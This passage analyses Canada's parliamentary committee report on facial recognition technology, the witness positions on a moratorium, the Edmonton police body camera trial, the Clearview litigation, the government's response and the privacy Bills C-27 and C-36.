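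The moratorium also leaves out political parties, unless a party counts as an industry, so it would probably not have covered the Liberal Party's nomination votes, one of McPhail's main examples. Yet the phrase "Canadian industries" is broad enough to include a bank that checks a customer's face before opening an account. The bank would presumably have had to consult the privacy commissioner or go to a judge, and if thousands of companies consulted the commissioner, the commissioner's staff might have had little time left for the RCMP.

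McPhail had put national security agencies beside the police at the top of her list, but Recommendation 3 called for a study of their uses rather than a moratorium. The government would refer military and intelligence uses, and any other state use with national security implications, to the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, whose members can examine secret material. That committee would then report its findings.

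The study could perhaps reveal things that the ethics committee could not learn. McSorley said that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, the country's spy agency, had refused to confirm whether it used facial recognition. If it does, it could continue to do so during the study. The recommendations also don't make clear which of them applies to the RCMP when it investigates terrorism.

### How many witnesses wanted a moratorium

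The committee stated in its report's summary that "a majority of witnesses" had recommended a moratorium, but the evidence it cited does not support this. Footnote 64 names 11 witnesses: Khoo, Thomasen, McPhail, Watkins, Wang, McSorley, Mohammad, Farooq, Israel, the foresight adviser Sanjay Khanna and Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada. That is a third of the official total of 33, or 35% of the 31 people who actually testified.

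The footnote also cites five briefs, including one from McSorley's coalition, which the list of witnesses already covers. Counting each of the other four as one supporter gives 15 supporters among 35 people or groups that testified or submitted separate briefs, or 43%. The footnote omits Bhandari, who wanted to ban police and government use outright, but including her would still not produce a majority.

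The committee could have made the more modest claim that, among witnesses who took a clear position, supporters of a moratorium far outnumbered opponents. Many witnesses took no clear position, and the report names only Larter, Stairs and Therrien as opponents. But the supporters disagreed about how broad a moratorium should be. The committee counted both Mohammad and McPhail as supporters, although Mohammad's pause for the RCMP and national security agencies was much narrower than the general one McPhail had endorsed.

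### Canadian police in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the police in Edmonton, Alberta, began testing body cameras with facial recognition. Six years earlier the manufacturer, the American company Axon, had said that police use of the technology raised serious ethical concerns, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. The cameras scanned for people on a "high risk" watch list of about 7,000, a figure that Police1's *Canada PD pilot program tests bodycams equipped with facial recognition technology* credits to the Associated Press. The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras* reports that up to 50 officers would wear the cameras until the end of the month, and that the police had flagged or issued a caution about 6,341 people.

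In this limited test, the cameras sent no alerts to officers on duty, and specialists reviewed the results later to see whether the equipment worked, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police first to test facial recognition body cams from Axon*. The force planned more tests in 2026 if it liked the results.

Edmonton police had sent a privacy assessment to Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, but did not wait for her approval. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports that McLeod said they needed it, and that the police replied they did not at the trial stage. A clear legal framework, McPhail's first condition, would have settled whether they needed approval before the trial began.

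Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that a critical fault prevented matching for a week during the trial and that the police asked for three more weeks in January. The outlet could not tell whether they got them.

The Edmonton, Ottawa, York, Peel and Halton police are not federal forces, so Recommendation 18 would not have stopped any of them, even if the government had adopted it in full. CCLA's proposed moratorium would have covered them all if Parliament had found a way to bind municipal police.

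It is less clear whether CCLA's ban would also have covered the Edmonton cameras. The police could argue that the use was targeted because they were looking for particular people. But a camera can find someone on a watch list only by checking the faces of other people who pass, nearly all of whom are under no suspicion.

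## The privacy law CCLA asked for and what the government did

McPhail suggested two ways to write the law that would end the moratorium. The first was a single data protection law for government and business, "grounded broadly in a human rights framework". The second, which she thought could work even better, was a set of narrower laws on biometrics (measurements of the body, such as faces and fingerprints) or on technologies that run on algorithms and large amounts of data.

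### Same software, different rules

The argument for a single privacy law is that it could give police and their software suppliers the same duties. McPhail told the committee that private companies sell facial recognition technology to police and national security agencies, but that buyers and sellers follow different privacy rules. In the Clearview affair, PIPEDA applied to the company, while the RCMP argued that the Privacy Act did not make it responsible for its supplier.

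McPhail did not explain what a human rights framework would add. McSorley was more specific about the private sector law. He wanted Parliament to base it on necessity and proportionality, so that a company would have to need the information it collected and have a purpose that justified the intrusion. PIPEDA, the existing private sector law, already contained a similar test, since the commissioners had found that Clearview's purpose would be inappropriate even with consent. Section 4 of the Privacy Act, which applies to the RCMP, sets a looser test, so a human rights framework would probably have changed more for the RCMP than for companies.

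A federal law of either kind would not have covered the Toronto police, because provincial law governs how they handle personal information. Polsky proposed replacing the federal, provincial and territorial laws with one that also covered non-profits and political parties. That law would have covered the Liberal Party's nomination votes, but the federal government could not have made the change without the provinces.

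McPhail recommended drawing on the narrower laws that other jurisdictions had passed or were considering, several of which the committee described in its report. Quebec requires organizations to report every biometric database to the province's privacy commission, which can suspend a database or order its destruction. In Illinois, a 2008 biometrics law allowed the ACLU to sue Clearview. In a May 2022 settlement, the company agreed to stop giving most private entities in the United States access to its database and to stop selling to Illinois police for five years. Canada's federal privacy commissioner could not have forced Clearview to accept such restrictions.

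Therrien thought broad principles let the police interpret privacy rules in their own interest, and the RCMP's reading of section 4 supports him. He still accepted, as a starting point, the usual argument for general privacy laws, that they do not go out of date when technology changes.

McPhail's dispute with Labonté mattered because any of these laws would have to treat a face as personal information. She called faces "some of the most sensitive personal information we have". Israel wanted both federal Acts to define biometric information as sensitive and to require express consent for its use.

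### Police secrecy

The RCMP's later testimony supported McPhail's view that police use of these tools had led to a "crisis of accountability". Sage said officers could obtain Clearview licences "as they saw fit" because the force had no policy, and that nobody had analyzed whether the software complied with the Charter.

McSorley had also told the committee about IntelCenter, an American company that offers a database of more than 700,000 images of people it associates with terrorism. Sage replied that the RCMP had only tried the software, and had stopped in March 2018 when it learned the software was not approved for operational use. In its report, the committee described RCMP officials as very reluctant to give complete answers.

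The recommendations on secrecy draw more on Brandusescu than on McPhail. Brandusescu said that companies could get around procurement rules by offering free trials, as Clearview had done, and wanted a public registry of these trials. Recommendation 5 would require federal institutions to disclose when they acquire facial recognition or other algorithmic tools, including through free trials. Recommendation 6 would have the government create a public registry of all algorithmic tools used by "any entity operating in Canada".

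Taken literally, the registry would have to list even the spam filter in a dentist's office. But the committee made both recommendations "subject to national security concerns", so the registry could leave out some of the law enforcement and national security tools that Brandusescu especially wanted it to cover.

Recommendation 7 also follows Brandusescu's advice. The Treasury Board, which sets administrative rules for federal departments, requires an algorithmic impact assessment before a department uses an automated decision system. Brandusescu noted that the only outside groups departments had consulted for the published assessments were companies. The committee recommended that civil society groups take part in the assessments and that departments monitor their systems more closely afterwards. It did not take up her proposal to remove companies linked to human rights abuses from the government's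 list of approved AI suppliers. Her example was Palantir, an American data analysis company.

Recommendation 10 calls for policies on how the public sector uses facial recognition. These "could include" advance public notice, public comment, consultation with marginalized groups and independent oversight. These measures would partly meet McPhail's conditions, but the government could follow the recommendation without adopting any of them.

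### Suppliers, scraping and impact assessments

Recommendation 1, on lawful suppliers, came from Therrien and would have settled his argument with the RCMP. Recommendation 17, aimed at the suppliers themselves, would amend both federal Acts to prohibit capturing images of Canadians from the internet or public spaces to fill facial recognition databases or "artificial intelligence algorithms". The last phrase is so broad that it could also stop companies from training image models on photographs from the web.

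The recommendation does not mention pictures that companies already have. Labonté had told the committee that firms with enormous collections of data had an advantage others could hardly match, and that nobody could go back and undo it. A ban on new scraping would leave Clearview's existing database intact and make it harder for others to compete with the company.

Recommendation 12 would make federal agencies seek the privacy commissioner's advice and file an impact assessment before adopting facial recognition. Israel had proposed mandatory assessments for companies as well, and wanted the commissioner to be able to restrict or pause a technology after reviewing it. The committee's version is weaker because an agency could go ahead despite the commissioner's objections. It would still be an improvement. McSorley said agencies often skipped the privacy assessments that a Treasury Board directive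 already required, or kept them secret.

### Consent and penalties

Under Recommendation 15, companies could collect biometric information only from people who opted in, and could not refuse goods or services to anyone who declined. Bhandari had recommended both rules. Israel and LaPlante also wanted companies to obtain express consent.

Diane Poitras, the president of Quebec's privacy commission, doubted that consent was always appropriate, because people have much less power than the state or a large corporation. She preferred a law that listed acceptable uses and prohibited others. The ban on refusing service deals with part of her objection, but it does not mention jobs, so it might not have given any more choice to the workers Watkins interviewed, who had to verify their faces to log in.

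McPhail called the commissioner's inability to issue binding orders one of the major gaps in Canadian privacy law. Khoo, Piovesan, McSorley, Israel and Therrien himself also wanted stronger powers for the office. In December 2021, the commissioners of British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec ordered Clearview to stop collecting people's images in their provinces and to delete those it had. Therrien had joined in the same findings about the company but could only make recommendations.

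Recommendation 16 would let the commissioner impose "meaningful penalties" on companies and government institutions. Penalties would probably work better on companies, because a fine paid by the RCMP would only move money within government. An order to stop using a tool would matter more to the RCMP than a fine.

### What CCLA and Citizen Lab thought of the report

CCLA strongly supported the committee's conclusions and called its 19 recommendations "generally strong". It considered the ban on scraping one of the most important and urged the government to impose the moratorium immediately. But it wanted Recommendation 10 to say "should" instead of "could". It also objected to the national security exception in Recommendation 9, on disclosing bias, because the risk of discrimination is particularly high in places such as the border.

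Citizen Lab, where Khoo was a fellow, was more critical. In *A Good Start* (2022), it also objected to the national security exceptions in Recommendations 5 and 6, and said federal courts had repeatedly reprimanded security agencies for a lack of candour. It regretted that the moratorium covered only federal police, who might get around it by working with local forces. Khoo nevertheless told The Lawyer's Daily that the moratorium was the report's most impactful recommendation.

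Citizen Lab's objection to the exceptions is the stronger one, because an agency that wants to keep a tool secret could invoke national security itself. The committee did not say who would check the claim.

### The government's response

The Government of Canada replied in a 16-page letter from François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister. He agreed outright only with Recommendation 2, on signs in airports, and Recommendation 7. He "acknowledged" many of the others, usually before describing an existing policy, Bill C-27 or a review of the Privacy Act.

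The government introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022, the day of the committee's last hearing. The bill would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules and created an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

| Recommendation | The government's answer |
|---|---|
| Lawful suppliers (1) | Existing policies cover suppliers, and the Privacy Act review would consider changes |
| Disclosure of tools and free trials (5) | Departments already disclose contracts over $10,000, with no plans to include smaller ones |
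| AI registry (6) | It might consider one for high-impact systems under C-27 |
| Civil society in impact assessments (7) | Agreed, and planned guidance encouraging departments to consult outsiders |
| Public notice and oversight (10) | Agreed on the importance of robust policies, and pointed to existing directives |
| Commissioner's advice and assessments (12) | Policy already requires assessments, and the review might put them into the Act |
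| Opt-in consent (15) | C-27 would strengthen consent, though some could still be implied |
| Penalties (16) | C-27 would allow penalties for companies, but the answer proposed none for government institutions |
| Scraping (17) | No specific ban, because privacy law should be neutral between technologies |

The government's weakest answer was on free trials. It said that a free trial with no intention of continued use was not an acquisition and so did not need to be reported. By that standard, the RCMP could have kept its 17 free Clearview accounts secret, which were exactly what Brandusescu wanted the government to disclose.

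Champagne neither accepted nor rejected the moratorium. He wrote that the Privacy Act already governed federal police, and that the options in the review included mandatory impact assessments, the power to audit, and binding compliance agreements between the commissioner and federal bodies. An agency could presumably refuse to sign an agreement, so these would be weaker than the binding orders McPhail had wanted. For companies, he argued that a technology-neutral law would stay relevant without constraining innovation, and noted that the commissioner had used PIPEDA's existing rules against Clearview.

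That example partly supports him. General rules were enough to establish that Clearview had broken the law, but they did not give the commissioner a way to make the company comply. Bill C-27 would have let the commissioner issue binding orders to companies and recommend penalties of up to 3% of global turnover or $10 million, whichever was higher. A new tribunal would have imposed the penalties.

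The bill was much less useful against the police. The government cited the bill's artificial intelligence provisions in response to the proposed ban on mass surveillance, but as the committee had noted, the obligations in those provisions would not have applied to government institutions.

### The end of Bill C-27

In June 2023, CCLA sent the government a reply on behalf of 12 organizations and a number of individuals. McPhail, by then at McMaster University, and four other witnesses from the study signed it. The Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF), which also signed, published the text as *Joint Letter of Concern regarding the government’s response to the ETHI Report*.

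The coalition thought the government had not adequately addressed the moratorium. It did not accept provincial jurisdiction over most police forces as an excuse, since the RCMP had more than 700 detachments and policed over 600 Indigenous communities. It also objected to the government's reliance on the Treasury Board directive. The directive exempted national security systems and anything departments had bought before April 2020, and the RCMP had bought its Clearview licences in October 2019.

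The government had offered C-27 as its answer to many recommendations. The signatories called the bill a necessary first step but wanted major changes. They wrote that it gave biometric information no special protection and let businesses use personal information without consent for certain activities. It also left the definition of a high-impact AI system to later regulations.

In 2021, the European Parliament called for a ban on police facial recognition in public spaces in a non-binding resolution. The letter's signatories wrongly wrote that the European Union had banned it that year, and cited the ban as a precedent.

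In October 2024, the House of Commons debated the committee's report. One member said the government had let two years go by "without implementing a single one of the recommendations" (openparliament.ca, 2024). This was a little unfair on Recommendation 7, which the government had agreed to carry out partly through guidance. But the member was right about the main recommendations, which needed legislation that Parliament had not passed.

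C-27 was still before a Commons committee in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued. This ended the session, and the bill lapsed along with the private sector reforms in Champagne's response.

### Clearview in court

McPhail had told the committee that Clearview was challenging the provincial orders, arguing that it would be difficult or impossible to comply, that Canadian privacy laws were unconstitutional, and that freedom of expression gave it a right to data from the internet. A group of Canadians had also filed a class action against Clearview under PIPEDA. After the committee published its report, IT World Canada reported that the company had responded to the suit by challenging the constitutionality of parts of that Act too.

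In December 2024, the Supreme Court of British Columbia upheld that province's order. In May 2025, Alberta's Court of King's Bench held that Alberta's privacy law applied to Clearview. But it also found that the law's exception for publicly available information was so narrow that it violated freedom of expression, partly because the law could also apply to ordinary search engines.

The Alberta ruling matters for Recommendation 17, which would restrict the collection of public images across the country. A ban limited to facial recognition databases would not affect ordinary search engines, so it might survive a similar challenge. The committee's wording about "artificial intelligence algorithms" would be harder to defend. This favours McPhail's narrower laws, because a law aimed at one harmful use restricts less expression than a general rule about public information.

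### Bill C-36

The government tried again on 15 June 2026 with Bill C-36, which would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform*, 2026). The Act would recognize privacy as a fundamental right (CP24, *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion*, 2026). This would bring the private sector closer to the human rights framework McPhail asked for. But C-36 is still a private sector law, so the RCMP's use of facial recognition would remain under the Privacy Act.

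Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, puts the bill's maximum penalty for companies at $10 million or 3% of global revenue, while Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) puts it at $25 million or 5%. The lower figures probably apply to administrative penalties and the higher ones to offences, as they did in C-27.

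A Digital Safety Commission appointed by the cabinet would enforce the new Act instead of the privacy commissioner, and would report to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, according to OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36*. OpenMedia, a digital rights group whose campaigns director signed CCLA's 2023 letter, welcomes the bill's stronger rules on consent and deletion but objects that Solomon is also responsible for attracting foreign AI investment. Experts disagree about the new regulator, which would oversee online safety as well as privacy, according to Global News' *How the federal government’s proposed digital regulator would work*.

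McPhail had asked for effective enforcement and independent oversight. C-36 would strengthen enforcement but arguably weaken independent oversight. It would also widen the division she wanted to close between the public and private sectors. The commissioner had investigated both Clearview and the RCMP. In a similar case under C-36, the new commission would investigate the company and the commissioner would investigate the police.

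The bill was still before Parliament in September 2026. According to Parliament Audit, the law professor Michael Geist estimates that even if the bill passes, it will not take effect until about 2030.
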